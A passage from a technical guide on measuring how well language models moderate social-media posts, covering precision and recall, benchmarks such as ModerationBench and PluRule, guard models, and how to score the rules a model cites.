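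Precision also depends on how common violations are. On posts where all the human judges agreed, Chou and colleagues found that models detected 95% to 98% of rude posts (sensitivity, another name for recall) and correctly passed 91% to 96% of the others (specificity). Suppose a model scores 95% on both. In a sample of 1,000 posts, half of them violating, it correctly flags 475 and wrongly flags 25, for a precision of 95%. In 1,000 posts with 27 violations, it correctly flags about 26 and wrongly flags about 49, so its precision drops to 35% even though its sensitivity and specificity are the same.

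Two of Chou and colleagues' choices probably raise their figures. They left out posts on which the judges disagreed, which removed the hardest cases. They also counted a post as flagged when a provider's content filter blocked it, so some of the measured performance comes from the filter rather than the model. Microsoft's filter blocked 136 posts in GPT-5's rudeness test.

### Decisions on ModerationBench

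Majumdar and colleagues tested ten open general-purpose models and two commercial ones. Each returned a JSON record with one category code, from S0 for no moderation to S10 for other unsafe content, and a confidence from 1 to 5. A program could score the decision by treating S0 as safe and every other code as unsafe.

The table gives F1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model on random posts, with the full policy in its prompt. Bluesky's deployed system combines automatic labels for images and video with human moderators. The last column is a baseline calculated from the share of unsafe posts alone.

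| Subset | Judged unsafe | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Bluesky's system | Flagging every post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Near-moderated | 34.6% | 0.83 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Moderated | 83.7% | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The moderated posts hardly distinguish a good system from one that flags everything. Bluesky's score of zero on near-moderated posts is also uninformative, because the researchers chose posts Bluesky had not labelled. Annotators judged about a third of these posts unsafe, which is more useful because it shows that Bluesky missed real violations. The researchers compared four models most closely, and none of them flagged a safe post under the full policy.

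On random posts, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67. In 1,000 posts with about 27 unsafe ones, this means it found 18 of the unsafe posts, missed 9, and wrongly flagged about 15 safe ones.

At 15 false alarms per 1,000 posts, the model would wrongly flag about 58,000 posts a day on a network the size of Bluesky. In its transparency report for 2025, Bluesky (2026) counts 1.41 billion posts for the year, or about 3.9 million a day. This error rate supports using the model to select posts for review, but not to remove them on its own.

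Recall is uncertain because it rests on so few posts. A true recall p is compatible with the result, at the usual 95% level, if the observed 0.67 lies within 1.96 standard errors of it:

|0.67 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 27)

Every value from about 0.48 to 0.81 satisfies this condition. The model might miss half of all violations or only a fifth.

The published scores seem to rest on slightly fewer posts. Recalls of 0.67, 0.62, 0.58 and 0.12 correspond to 16, 15, 14 and 3 posts out of 24, and an appendix to the paper gives the unsafe share as 2.4%. The evaluation left out the dataset's video posts, which may account for the difference. With 16 of 24, the range is 0.47 to 0.82.

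The model's advantage over Bluesky's system is large enough to hold despite this uncertainty. The deployed system found about 3 of the 24 unsafe posts, which puts its recall between 0.04 and 0.31. Its precision was 1.00, but three flags are too few to estimate precision reliably. The comparison also favours the model because it read every post, while Bluesky's labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats come from human moderators who review what users report. Some of the posts the system missed may never have been reported.

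The differences between the models are less certain. GPT-5.6 Terra caught only two fewer posts than Gemini, for a recall of 0.58. Its F1 was lower, at 0.41, mainly because its precision was 0.31. Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, matched Gemini's recall but raised more false alarms, and had an F1 of 0.52.

### Policy detail, examples and guard models

Majumdar and colleagues also varied how much of the policy the models received. The shortest version had 242 words of label descriptions. Other versions added Bluesky's community guidelines, which explain the reasons for the rules, or detailed notes on what each label covers and excludes, or both. The detailed notes improved every model, roughly halving the share of posts flagged and raising F1 by up to 25%. The guidelines alone helped some models, particularly the Qwen family.

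Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. A model given only a short definition of rudeness may flag any swearing, whereas the notes exempt crude language that isn't aimed at a person or group. These models did better with the full policy than with the label descriptions alone, although OpenAI recommends much shorter policies for gpt-oss-safeguard. The extra text slowed Gemma 4 from about 61 posts a minute to 49.

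Bluesky does not publish its moderators' detailed rules, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet to draft most of the notes from the documentation of Hive, the commercial image classifier Bluesky uses. The experiment therefore supports detailed policies in general but does not show how well models apply Bluesky's internal rules.

Labelled examples can replace most of the policy text. With ten typical posts for each label, Gemini reached an F1 of 0.59, almost the same as with the full policy, but at 2.7 times the cost. Gemma 4's recall rose from 0.67 to 0.92, while its precision fell from 0.42 to 0.31. Choosing the past cases most similar to the post under review worked worse than using typical examples. Across ten models, it raised the share of safe random posts wrongly flagged from 13.6% to 28.7%. Majumdar and colleagues suspect that the models matched superficial features of the examples.

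Two guard models did worse than general-purpose ones. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on its own list of harms, had an F1 of 0.14 on random posts, while Llama 4 Scout, the general model it is based on, had 0.44. Giving Llama Guard the Bluesky policy raised its score only to 0.24, and it still passed targeted insults that the policy classed as rude.

Shieldstral, a guard model built to accept custom policies, found 96% of the unsafe posts in a random sample but flagged 34% of the whole sample, for an F1 of 0.13. The Mistral model used for comparison scored 0.35. Model size may have contributed to the gap, since Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters and the Mistral model has 24 billion. The test method may also have contributed. The researchers ran Shieldstral once for each of ten labels and flagged a post if any score reached the default threshold of 0.5, which gave every safe post ten chances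 of a false alarm. An operator could use its own labelled posts to choose a higher threshold. The study did not include gpt-oss-safeguard or CoPE, so its results don't settle whether a guard model trained to follow written policies can moderate a social network.

### Estimating recall with fewer labels

An operator would need about 340 violating posts to estimate a recall of 0.67 to within five percentage points. If 2.7% of traffic violates the policy, the operator would have to label about 12,600 randomly sampled posts to find that many.

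*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends stratified sampling to reduce the labeling work. A classifier sorts all posts into groups by how likely they are to break a rule. People label a random sample from each group, and a program weights each group's results by its size.

Suppose a service has a million posts, and a classifier puts 50,000 in a high-risk group and 950,000 in a low-risk group. Annotators label 500 from each. Each high-risk post in the sample then represents 100 posts, and each low-risk post represents 1,900.

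| Group | Violations in sample | Found by the model | Violations represented | Found, represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 200 | 160 | 20,000 | 16,000 |
| Low risk | 5 | 1 | 9,500 | 1,900 |
| Total | 205 | 161 | 29,500 | 17,900 |

Recall appears to be 161 / 205 = 0.79 without weights, but weighting lowers it to 17,900 / 29,500 = 0.61 because the model missed most of the low-risk violations. The estimated share of violating posts is 2.95%, compared with 20.5% in the raw sample. Five posts account for almost a third of the weighted violations, so the operator should label more low-risk posts before relying on these estimates.

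A poor classifier makes this method less efficient but doesn't bias its estimates, because people decide the labels. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) presents Pinterest's system, which also uses a model to guide the sampling but has a language model assign the labels. This makes daily estimates affordable, but the labelling model's errors affect them. Pinterest therefore analyses how sensitive the results are to those errors and uses human-checked gold sets when it adds a policy.

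### Scoring several policies at once

A service often checks a post against several policies, for example on hate, harassment and spam. A test can score each policy's label separately or count a post as correct only if every label is right. OpenAI used the stricter method in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), putting several policies in one prompt and requiring the model to match the answer key on all of them.

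| Model | All policies correct |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |

These figures can't be compared directly with gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's higher F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI's public moderation dataset from 2022, because the two scores measure different things. A model that is right 92.6% of the time on each of ten policies, with independent errors, gets all ten right on 0.926¹⁰ = 46% of posts. With three policies, the same 46% would mean only about 77% accuracy on each.

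OpenAI does not state how many policies it used, so readers cannot calculate the accuracy on a single policy from 46.3%. Knowing the number would not be enough either, because errors on different policies are rarely independent. With ten policies at 92.6% each, the joint score could be anywhere from 26%, if no post had more than one error, to 92.6%, if the errors on all ten policies were on the same posts.

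The comparison between models is more informative, since all of them were scored on the same test. Training for moderation raised the 120-billion-parameter model's score almost 14 points above that of the gpt-oss model it is based on. Its 3-point lead over gpt-5-thinking is harder to judge, because OpenAI doesn't report the number of test items or a margin of error. The test is also internal, so outsiders can't repeat it.

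The strict score matters to an operator when software acts on every label. If a flag under one policy is enough to remove a post, a mistake on a second policy may not affect the outcome, so precision and recall for each policy are more useful.

### Testing again after a change

A new model version or a reworded rule can change decisions unintentionally. A regression test reruns the same posts after each change and compares the new records with the stored ones. If the records have fixed fields, a program can list every post whose decision, rule or severity changed. Comparing free text would also flag posts where only the model's phrasing changed.

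Suppose the forum narrows E1 so that it protects only the quoted words. The operator first updates the answer key for posts in which a member quotes an insult and adds one of their own. Those decisions should change from allow to remove. If the rerun also changes decisions on advertisements, the new wording has had a side effect.

A single overall score can hide such effects. Suppose 30 of 1,000 decisions change, with 20 changes correcting an error and 10 introducing one. Accuracy rises by one percentage point, but if changes were equally likely to correct or introduce an error, a split at least this uneven would occur about 10% of the time. The ten new errors may also all concern quoted insults, which would be a serious fault in an otherwise better version. The program can group the changes by rule, and a person can read all 30.

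The operator should also run the old version twice to learn how many decisions change when nothing else has. In ModerationBench, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 kept the same decision on 95% and 96% of random posts across all four versions of the policy text. The remaining 4% to 5% is still more than the share of random posts that were unsafe.

This test compares decisions under successive versions of a policy. Tests that deliberately alter a rule to see whether the model follows it need a separate design. In both cases, an operator who keeps rewording the policy until the model decides the test posts correctly will fit the policy to those posts. The operator can check whether the improvement carries over to new posts by using a second labelled set that nobody consults while editing.

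## Scoring the cited rule

A test that scores only decisions cannot detect when a model removes a violating post but cites the wrong rule. To score citations, the operator needs an answer key that lists the rule each violating post breaks. The operator also needs to count violations the model missed separately from those it flagged under the wrong rule.

### Three scores for a citation

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, use exact-match accuracy and violating-rule recall to score how well a model selects rules. A third score, citation accuracy given detection, can be calculated from their published figures.

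- Exact-match accuracy is the share of all posts on which the model names the annotated rule, or correctly reports that the post breaks no rule.
- Violating-rule recall is the share of violating posts on which the model names the annotated rule.
- Citation accuracy given detection is the share of correctly flagged posts on which the model names the annotated rule.

A simple product links the last two:

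violating-rule recall = detection recall × citation accuracy given detection

Detection recall is the share of violating posts that the model flags, even if it cites the wrong rule. The table compares two invented models on 100 violating and 100 acceptable posts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Violating, right rule cited | 57 | 57 |
| Violating, wrong rule cited | 3 | 38 |
| Violating, missed | 40 | 5 |
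| Acceptable, passed | 80 | 80 |
| Acceptable, flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Exact-match accuracy | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| Violating-rule recall | 57% | 57% |
| Citation accuracy given detection | 95% | 60% |

The two models have the same exact-match accuracy and violating-rule recall, but they make different errors. Model A misses 40 violations, but when it does flag one, it nearly always cites the right rule. Model B misses only 5 violations but cites the wrong rule on 38, so the forum will misinform those members if it tells them which rule they broke. Model A needs to flag more posts, while clearer rule definitions might help Model B.

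Exact-match accuracy also depends on the share of violating posts in the test set. If that share is v, then

exact-match accuracy = v × violating-rule recall + (1 − v) × no-violation recall

No-violation recall is the share of acceptable posts that the model passes. Few posts in ordinary traffic break a rule, so the score depends almost entirely on no-violation recall.

A table with the annotated rules as rows and the cited rules as columns shows which rules the model confuses. If most of Model B's 38 errors were threats cited as insults, the operator would know which two definitions to rewrite. Common rules dominate any overall score, so the operator should also score each rule separately and average the results with equal weight (a macro average).

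These scores treat every acceptable post alike. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, extracts a rule number from a model's answer only when the model chooses to remove the comment. This kind of test cannot show whether a model allowed a quoted insult under the right exception. To score that, the forum's operator would have to list E1 separately from "none" in the answer key.

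### Rule citation on Reddit

*PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of rule citation built from 13,371 violations in 1,989 Reddit communities, covering 2,885 rules and nine languages. A model receives a comment with the community's description and full list of rules, and must choose one rule or "No rules broken".

The labels come from Reddit's own moderators, who sometimes reply publicly to a comment to explain which rule it broke. Kachwala and colleagues collected about 9 million moderator comments from public archives, along with the communities' current rules. They then matched the two in several steps:

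1. An embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that a program can compare meanings, scored each moderator comment against every rule of its community.
2. A program kept a match if its similarity score was above 0.79, but discarded the comment if more than one rule scored above 0.75.
3. The researchers rebuilt the discussion around each violation and dropped cases with deleted text or other missing context.
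4. A language model read the remaining 16,289 matches and kept the 82% in which the moderator was enforcing the rule, not merely discussing it.

Three of the researchers checked 100 of the moderator comments by hand. All three chose the same rule for 85 comments, and the automatic label was right on every one. Only two agreed on another 12, and the label matched their choice on 8 of those. One researcher settled the last 3, and the label was right on all of them. Overall, the label was right on 96 of the 100 comments, which is compatible with a true rate of about 90% to 98%.

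This check covers the step from the moderator's comment to the rule. It doesn't test whether the moderator chose the best rule or whether the member's comment broke other rules too. The sample was limited to English-speaking communities.

Each violating comment has a compliant partner from the same Reddit post, at the same depth in the discussion or one level higher. If several comments qualified, the researchers chose the one that shared the most earlier comments with the violating comment. A model can't do well on these pairs by learning that certain topics attract violations. The compliant label means only that no moderator had replied to the comment, so some of these comments may be violations that moderators missed, as Kumar and colleagues' review of errors suggested for another community.

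The table gives results on the 2,834 test pairs. The models also received the discussion, the original post with its images, and labels showing which user wrote what. Qwen3-VL is a family of open models that read text and images, and its "Thinking" versions write a reasoning trace before answering.

| Model | Exact-match accuracy | Violating-rule recall | No-violation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 57.6% | 42.6% | 72.7% |
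| GPT-5.2, low reasoning effort | 57.4% | 41.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B Instruct | 52.3% | 31.6% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B Thinking | 49.5% | 40.3% | 58.6% |
| Always "No rules broken" | 50.0% | 0% | 100% |

Kachwala and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 does only slightly better than a trivial baseline. The size of its lead depends on the weight given to violating comments. The baseline never names a rule, so its entire 50% score comes from compliant comments. When the researchers gave violating comments twice the weight, GPT-5.2 scored 52.6% and the baseline 33.3%, which widened the lead from about 8 points to 19.

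The results for the two larger Qwen models also show why exact-match accuracy should be reported alongside separate results for violating and compliant comments. The Thinking version has lower overall accuracy because it wrongly flags 41% of compliant comments, but it names the right rule on more of the violating ones (40.3%, almost as many as GPT-5.2).

GPT-5.2 failed to name the annotated rule on 57.4% of violating comments. The published results don't separate the violations it missed from those it flagged under another rule, so when it did detect a violation, it could have cited the right rule anywhere from 42.6% to 100% of the time. The table shows that for every 100 violating and 100 compliant comments, it cited the right rule 42.6 times and wrongly flagged 27.3 compliant comments. At most 42.6 / (42.6 + 27.3) = 61% of its citations were therefore right, and any wrong rules cited on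 violating comments would lower that share.

More context and more reasoning helped little. GPT-5.2 scored 55.0% with only the comment, the rules and the community's description, and at most 57.7% with more context. The difference between low and high reasoning effort was not statistically significant. GPT-5.2 is older than GPT-5.6 Terra, which Majumdar and colleagues tested on Bluesky posts, so newer models may do better.

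### Easy and difficult rules

GPT-5.2's exact-match accuracy varied with the kind of rule. It was 69% on pairs involving civility rules and 63% on self-promotion, but 47% on rules that require evidence, 44% on relevance and 43% on low-effort comments. A model can recognise an insult from general knowledge, but what counts as low effort differs between a community for jokes and one for history.

Some of these figures rest on very few comments. Mazzoni and Failla list 467 test pairs for civility but only 21 for low effort. A score of 43% on the 42 comments in those 21 pairs is compatible with a true rate between about 29% and 58%, so it doesn't show that the model did worse than the 50% baseline. The scores for relevance and evidence don't show this either. GPT-5.2 failed most clearly on rules about location, such as a ban on posts about other cities, scoring 30% on 25 pairs.

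Kachwala and colleagues suggest that models do better on rules that many communities share. But across all rule types, accuracy was only weakly related to how many communities had such a rule, and the relation was statistically significant only for Qwen3-VL-8B. Their argument rests mainly on rules about civility and self-promotion, which are by far the most common types.

The rules date from November 2025, while the comments date from 2005 to 2023. Matching by meaning can still work if a rule was renumbered or reworded, but a community may have added, dropped or substantially changed rules in between. The benchmark also leaves out violations that moderators removed without explanation, which probably include the most serious ones. An operator can avoid both problems by storing the policy version with each decision and requiring moderators to record the rule they applied.

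### A citation that may not be wrong

One of PluRule's examples comes from a community about Santa Monica, California. In December 2020 its members were discussing a lawsuit over a hotel's redevelopment. One member argued that hotels bring customers and tax revenue. Another replied "You must work for Dell", accused Dell of avoiding taxes on the hotel, and called him a "right wing a-hole".

The annotated rule is rule 6, which forbids calling people paid shills just because they disagree. GPT-5.2 chose rule 2, "Respect other redditors", and described the "right wing a-hole" remark as a personal attack in its reasoning trace. The benchmark counts this choice as an error.

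The model's reason is weak. Rule 2 protects users of the community, and the insult is aimed at Dell, who doesn't appear to be taking part in the discussion. But rule 2 also requires members to disagree gracefully and without personal attacks, and "You must work for Dell" arguably breaks that part. A moderator could use that wording to defend the citation, though it is missing from the model's reason.

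Rule 6 is still the better answer because it describes the offence more precisely. Rule 2 would be wrong if the community's policy gave specific rules precedence over general ones. The seven listed rules contain no such instruction, so an answer key that accepts only one rule is stricter here than the policy.

The example also shows why the operator should score the evidence separately. The decision is right and the citation is defensible, but the passage given to support it doesn't break the cited rule. A reviewer could see the problem immediately with the field for a quoted passage described earlier.

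PluRule excludes moderator comments that closely resemble several rules, but a moderator who saw two violations may have mentioned only one. A model that cites the other rule is then marked wrong, even though its citation is defensible. Nobody has published a count of how many of PluRule's apparent errors are of this kind. Violating-rule recall is therefore a lower limit on how often a model's citation is defensible, apart from errors in the labels.

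### Adding past decisions to the prompt

Mazzoni and Failla tested whether past moderation decisions help a model choose the rule. They used Jev and Laya, two "System One Models", which read ordinary text and return a choice from a fixed list with a probability for each option. These models generate no text, so they can't cite a rule outside the list or write a rationale.

The researchers first ran the models on PluRule's six largest communities, which provided 12,742 comments. In one condition, the model received the community's rules. In the other, it also received the five most similar past comments from the same community and the decision on each. The list of permitted answers was the same in both, so any difference came from the past decisions.

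They repeated the comparison on HateModerate, a set of sentences labelled under 41 parts of Facebook's hate-speech policy. The table gives Jev's results, with citation accuracy calculated from the two recall figures.

| Test | Past decisions | Detection recall | Citation accuracy given detection | Violating-rule recall | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PluRule, six communities | no | 60.4% | 61.4% | 37.1% | 52.7% |
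| PluRule, six communities | yes | 74.4% | 83.7% | 62.3% | 65.1% |
| HateModerate | no | 98.2% | 28.1% | 27.6% | 29.4% |
| HateModerate | yes | 96.5% | 56.3% | 54.3% | 51.6% |

On PluRule, past decisions helped Jev detect violations and name the right rule. On HateModerate, Jev flagged nearly every violating sentence even without past decisions, and the whole gain in violating-rule recall came from citing the right rule more often. Detection recall fell slightly, but the accuracy of the yes-or-no decision rose from 71.2% to 76.6% because Jev flagged fewer acceptable sentences.

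In the six-community test, a past decision could come from any other discussion in the dataset, including one in PluRule's test set. A stricter check drew past decisions only from the training set and used a fuller version of the input. On 637 test pairs from the same communities, violating-rule recall still rose from 43.0% to 62.3%, so the improvement doesn't depend on access to other test cases.

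The gain was much smaller across all communities, where violating-rule recall rose from 35.3% to 43.9%. One likely reason is that many communities had no past cases in the training set. It covers 861 of the 1,989 communities, and each of the other 1,128 contributes a single pair to the test, so no past decisions were available for about 40% of the pairs. A new forum would also lack past decisions until its moderators had built up a record.

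Shortening the list of permitted rules produced a misleading improvement. When Jev could choose only from rules that appeared in the retrieved decisions, and saw no rule descriptions, its exact-match accuracy across all communities was 58.3%, slightly above GPT-5.2's best score. But Jev named the right rule on only 26.5% of violating comments, because the right rule was often missing from the list. Its overall score was still high because it passed 90% of compliant comments.

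By contrast, with the HateModerate policy and no past decisions, Laya flagged every violating sentence but named the right rule on only 10.4% of them. Adding past decisions raised this to 25.4%. In the six PluRule communities, past decisions raised Laya's violating-rule recall from 1.6% to 5.4%, but its exact-match accuracy fell slightly. An operator can't assume that a method that helps one model will help another.

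Giving models similar past cases has had mixed results on ModerationBench's posts. In Majumdar and colleagues' tests, it led models to flag more safe posts. But when Mazzoni and Failla gave Jev five similar cases, its accuracy at telling safe posts from unsafe ones rose from 84.0% to 86.7%. The mix of examples may explain part of the difference. Majumdar and colleagues supplied ten posts for each of nine harm labels and only ten safe ones. Jev received the five nearest posts whatever their label, and 70% of the posts in that test were safe. An operator who retrieves past decisions should include posts that moderators reviewed and allowed.

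A correct citation also doesn't prove that the model applied the text of the rule. In another HateModerate condition, Jev received no policy, only five similar sentences labeled with arbitrary codes instead of policy names. It still chose the right code for 40.7% of violating sentences, which it can only have done by comparing each sentence with the five examples.

A model can also learn from past decisions through training. In *Asking for It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026) present ModQ, which reads a comment with the community's full list of rules and identifies the best fit. They trained two versions on moderation data from Reddit and Lemmy, a network of independently run forums with public moderation logs. One treats the task as multiple choice. The other is extractive, meaning it answers by marking a stretch of the supplied text, so it cannot invent a rule.

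Samory and colleagues report that both versions beat earlier methods and also work on communities and rules absent from the training data. This matters to an operator whose rules change, because a classifier with a fixed set of rule labels would have to be retrained for each new rule.

### Near misses in a hierarchy of rules

Long policies often arrange their rules in levels, such as sections and clauses. If the answer key lists H2.f and the model cites H2.c, the citation has the right section but the wrong clause. Exact-match accuracy scores this the same as a citation to an unrelated section.

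*Towards Trustworthy Multimodal Moderation via Policy-Aligned Reasoning and Hierarchical Labeling* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses such levels to train Hi-Guard, a moderation system for the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu. A small model first filters out safe posts. A larger one then reads the rule definitions and names a path through four levels: domain, topic, subtype and behaviour. For a post about teenagers drinking in a bar, the path is minors, inappropriate behaviour, delinquent social atmosphere, and underage drinking.

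During training, the model receives a reward at each of four levels: 1 for a correct label, 0 for an unrelated label, and −2^(l−1) at level l for a sibling, which is a wrong label under the same parent as the correct one. The penalty for a sibling is therefore 1, 2, 4 and 8 points from the top level to the bottom. The accuracy reward is the average over the four levels.

| Where the path first goes wrong | Reward at each level | Average |
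|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Behaviour | 1, 1, 1, −8 | −1.25 |
| Subtype | 1, 1, −4, 0 | −0.50 |
| Topic | 1, −2, 0, 0 | −0.25 |
| Domain | −1, 0, 0, 0 | −0.25 |

The largest penalty in the table is for the nearest miss. This makes sense in training, because the model tends to confuse closely related categories. Confusing safe with risky content carries an even heavier penalty. If the formula were used to score finished records, however, it would rank a model that always found the right subtype but the wrong behaviour below one that never found the right domain.

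To evaluate a system, an operator should report the share of citations that are right at each level, such as section and clause. Suppose a system flags 100 violations and cites the right section for 95 of them but the right clause for only 60. The operator can then use the cited section to send posts to the right team of reviewers, but should check the clause before quoting it to members.

Li and colleagues don't publish accuracy by level. They report 86.5% overall accuracy on 10,000 posts in 20 categories, but 8,000 of those posts were safe, so a model that labeled every post "No Risk" would score 80%. The averages over the risky categories are more informative, with 80.5% recall and 59.3% precision. In a ten-day sample of live posts, recall was 79.1% and precision was 51.1%.

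The researchers added the parts of the system one at a time, which shows what each contributed. Replacing flat labels with four-level paths raised precision from 55.9% to 60.5% and lowered recall by about one point. The graded reward then raised recall from 77.8% to 80.5% and lowered precision by about one point.

A cited path can be correct at every level without a reason to support it. In one published example, Hi-Guard placed a set of studio photographs of children in the annotated category, which covers inappropriate clothing, but its reasoning trace never established that the rule applied. According to the trace, it was unclear whether the post contained any risk, and caution was appropriate.

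### Quoted rules in ModerationBench

Some policies have no rule numbers, so a model can cite them only by quoting them. To test this, Majumdar and colleagues had a model label a post, then asked it for a short explanation and word-for-word policy excerpts that supported the label. If the model had judged the post acceptable, it had to quote the text that explained why.

For this analysis, the researchers divided the policy they had assembled for Bluesky into 177 rules. These were 11 label definitions, 88 statements from the community guidelines, and 78 details on what the labels cover or exclude. They used the posts that Bluesky itself had labelled, because the models disagreed most often on those.

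Gemma 4 never quoted 50.3% of the policy's rules, and Qwen3.5 never quoted 47.5%. Both models left the same 71 rules (40.1%) unquoted. For the commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, the share that neither quoted was 36.7%.

These gaps aren't necessarily errors. The guidelines also cover copyright, fake accounts and ban evasion, but Bluesky labeled these posts for things such as nudity, rudeness and threats, so a rule about copyright should rarely come up. The answer key lists the correct label for each post but not which of the 177 rules apply, so the counts can't show whether a model overlooked a relevant rule.

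The researchers then compared how often each model quoted each rule. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two models rank the rules by frequency in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, the correlation was 0.82 on posts where they chose the same label and 0.58 on posts where they chose different labels. For Gemma 4 and Gemini, it was 0.87 and 0.48, respectively.

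Such a drop is expected because if one model labels an image pornographic and another labels it sexually suggestive, each will usually quote the definition of its own label. The frequencies are also noisier for disagreements, since there are fewer of them. Because the models chose their quotations after the decision, they may have selected text to fit it. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that different readings of the policy caused the disagreements.

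A high correlation also does not show that two models quote the same rule for the same post. Suppose one model quotes R1 on the first half of a test set and R2 on the second half, and another does the reverse. Their totals for each rule would be identical, although they never quoted the same rule for the same post. An operator has to compare their quotations post by post to find out how often they agree.

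Two of the researchers also reviewed each disagreement between Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. They judged which model had made the better decision and, separately, which had given better policy support for its own decision. They could choose either model, both or neither. The two researchers' agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.27 on decisions and 0.25 on support.

One of the posts was a crude remark about Christ that ended by insulting the reader. Gemma 4 called it intolerant because it targeted Christian beliefs, and Qwen3.5 called it rude because of its language. One reviewer accepted both decisions and both sets of quotations, while the other preferred Gemma 4's decision and quotations. When one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, the reviewers agreed on which model gave better support in 60% of cases, but on which made the better decision in only 40%.

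With so little agreement between reviewers, a ranking of models by the quality of their quotations would depend heavily on who did the ranking. Reviewers may agree more on a narrower question, such as whether a quoted rule applies to the post at all, but the operator would have to measure that agreement.

### Testing a quotation

A quotation must appear in the policy, and the rule it comes from must apply to the post.

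A program can run the existence test by searching the policy for the quoted text, ignoring differences in spacing, capital letters and quotation marks. If it finds the text in exactly one rule, it stores that rule's identifier in the record. If it finds no match, it marks the quotation as failed.

A quotation can also match several rules. In the policy that Majumdar and colleagues used, most label definitions contain the words "shall not contain", and two separate exceptions for rude language end with "is allowed and should not be labeled". Either phrase alone appears in the policy but doesn't identify a specific rule. The program should request a longer quotation or mark the citation as ambiguous.

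The study's appendix gives the wording of the follow-up question and charts of how often the models quoted each rule. Neither explains how the researchers matched quotations to the 177 rules or how they treated inexact ones. The matching method could affect the results, because a strict search would discard a quotation with one changed word, while a loose search might assign it to the wrong rule.

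Loose matching can also accept a quotation that reverses the rule. The forum's exception E1 states that members may quote abuse in order to report it. If a model wrote "members may not quote abuse in order to report it", nine of its ten words would match, but the added "not" would reverse the meaning. A program can use approximate matching to find the rule the model was probably citing, but it should still report the quotation as inexact.

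When a policy's rules have identifiers, it is simpler for the model to cite an identifier, such as E1, and for the program to copy that rule's text into the record. The quotation is then always accurate, so only its relevance needs testing.

The validator that checks records for contradictory fields can also do part of the relevance test. Given a table of the decisions and labels each rule can support, it can reject a record that removes a post under R2 but quotes E1, or one that labels a post as a threat but quotes the definition of nudity.

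The rest of the scoring requires a reviewer. The operator shows the reviewer the post, the quoted rule and the full policy, but not the model's decision or rationale, which might influence the reviewer's answer. The reviewer decides whether the rule applies and marks the words in the post that support applying it. The reviewer needs the full policy because an exception can override a rule. For example, R2 appears to apply to the forum member's quoted insult until the reviewer reads exception E1.

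The operator should mix in some rules that the model didn't cite, including closely related ones. If reviewers accept many of these too, their approval of the model's citations means little. Two reviewers should judge at least part of the sample so that the operator can calculate kappa.

Suppose a test collects 200 quotations. The program finds 190 of them in the policy, and reviewers judge 152 of those relevant. The existence rate is 95% and the relevance rate among existing quotations is 80%, but only 76% of all quotations are both real and relevant. Reporting only the 95% would greatly overstate the system's reliability.

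### When several rules are correct

Accepting a single rule as correct is fair only if careful readers of the policy would choose the same one. Otherwise, the answer key should list every rule that a reviewer could defend.

The simplest case is a post that breaks two rules independently. If the schema allows only one citation, the operator can accept either rule, unless the policy gives one precedence. Mazzoni and Failla left 175 HateModerate sentences out of their test because each fell under more than one part of the policy and the models could return only one. Their scores therefore don't cover posts with several violations.

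If the schema permits a list of rules, the operator can score the list by precision and recall. This matters because models differ in how many rules they cite. In an example from *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for posts that break several rules, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 cited two categories for an antisemitic joke, and Gemini 2.5 Pro cited five, including the same two. If the answer key listed only those two, Gemini's list would have a recall of 100% but a precision of 40%.

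Overlapping rules are harder to score, because one act may fit both a general rule and a specific one, as in the Santa Monica discussion. If the policy gives the specific rule precedence, the key should list only that one. Otherwise the operator can accept both for the current test and add an order of precedence before the next. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) takes a more systematic approach to posts with images and text. It first compiles an inventory of rules and the relations between them, with a third expert settling disputes, and then marks which rules are active in each case.

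Disagreement between annotators is another reason to accept alternatives. If two trained people still choose different rules after discussing a post, the key can list both, provided each person can point to the words in the post and the policy that support their choice. This requirement helps keep out rules chosen by mistake.

The operator should list the alternatives before looking at any model's output. Otherwise, whatever the model cited is easy to justify, and the key will gradually come to match that model. When an unexpected citation looks defensible, reviewers can judge it without knowing whether it came from the model or the original key. If they accept it, the operator should rescore every model against the revised key.

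A report can then give a strict score, which counts only the annotated rule as correct, and a lenient one, which counts any accepted rule. Model B in the earlier table flagged 95 violating posts and cited the annotated rule on 57. If reviewers accepted 19 of its 38 other citations, its citation accuracy given detection would be 60% on the strict measure and 80% on the lenient one.

Lenient scoring favours a model that always cites the broadest rule. "Respect other redditors" arguably covers almost any hostile comment, but a member learns less from it than from the rule against accusing people of being paid shills. The operator can detect this by comparing how often the model and the human annotators cite each broad rule.

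## Checking that the decision follows the supplied rules

A model can cite the right rule without having used it. Most services ban threats and insults, so a model can judge a post by its general sense of harm from training and then cite whichever rule fits. Its decisions and citations will match the answer key until the operator writes an unusual rule. *LPG* (2026), which presents a guard model that returns the numbers of the violated rules, describes this as a weakness of free-form reasoning, in which a model tends to skim the policy and fall back on what it learned in training.

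To test whether the decision follows the supplied rules, the operator changes the policy and leaves the post as it is. If the policy determines the decision, the record should change if the edit affects that post and stay the same otherwise.

### Editing the forum's policy

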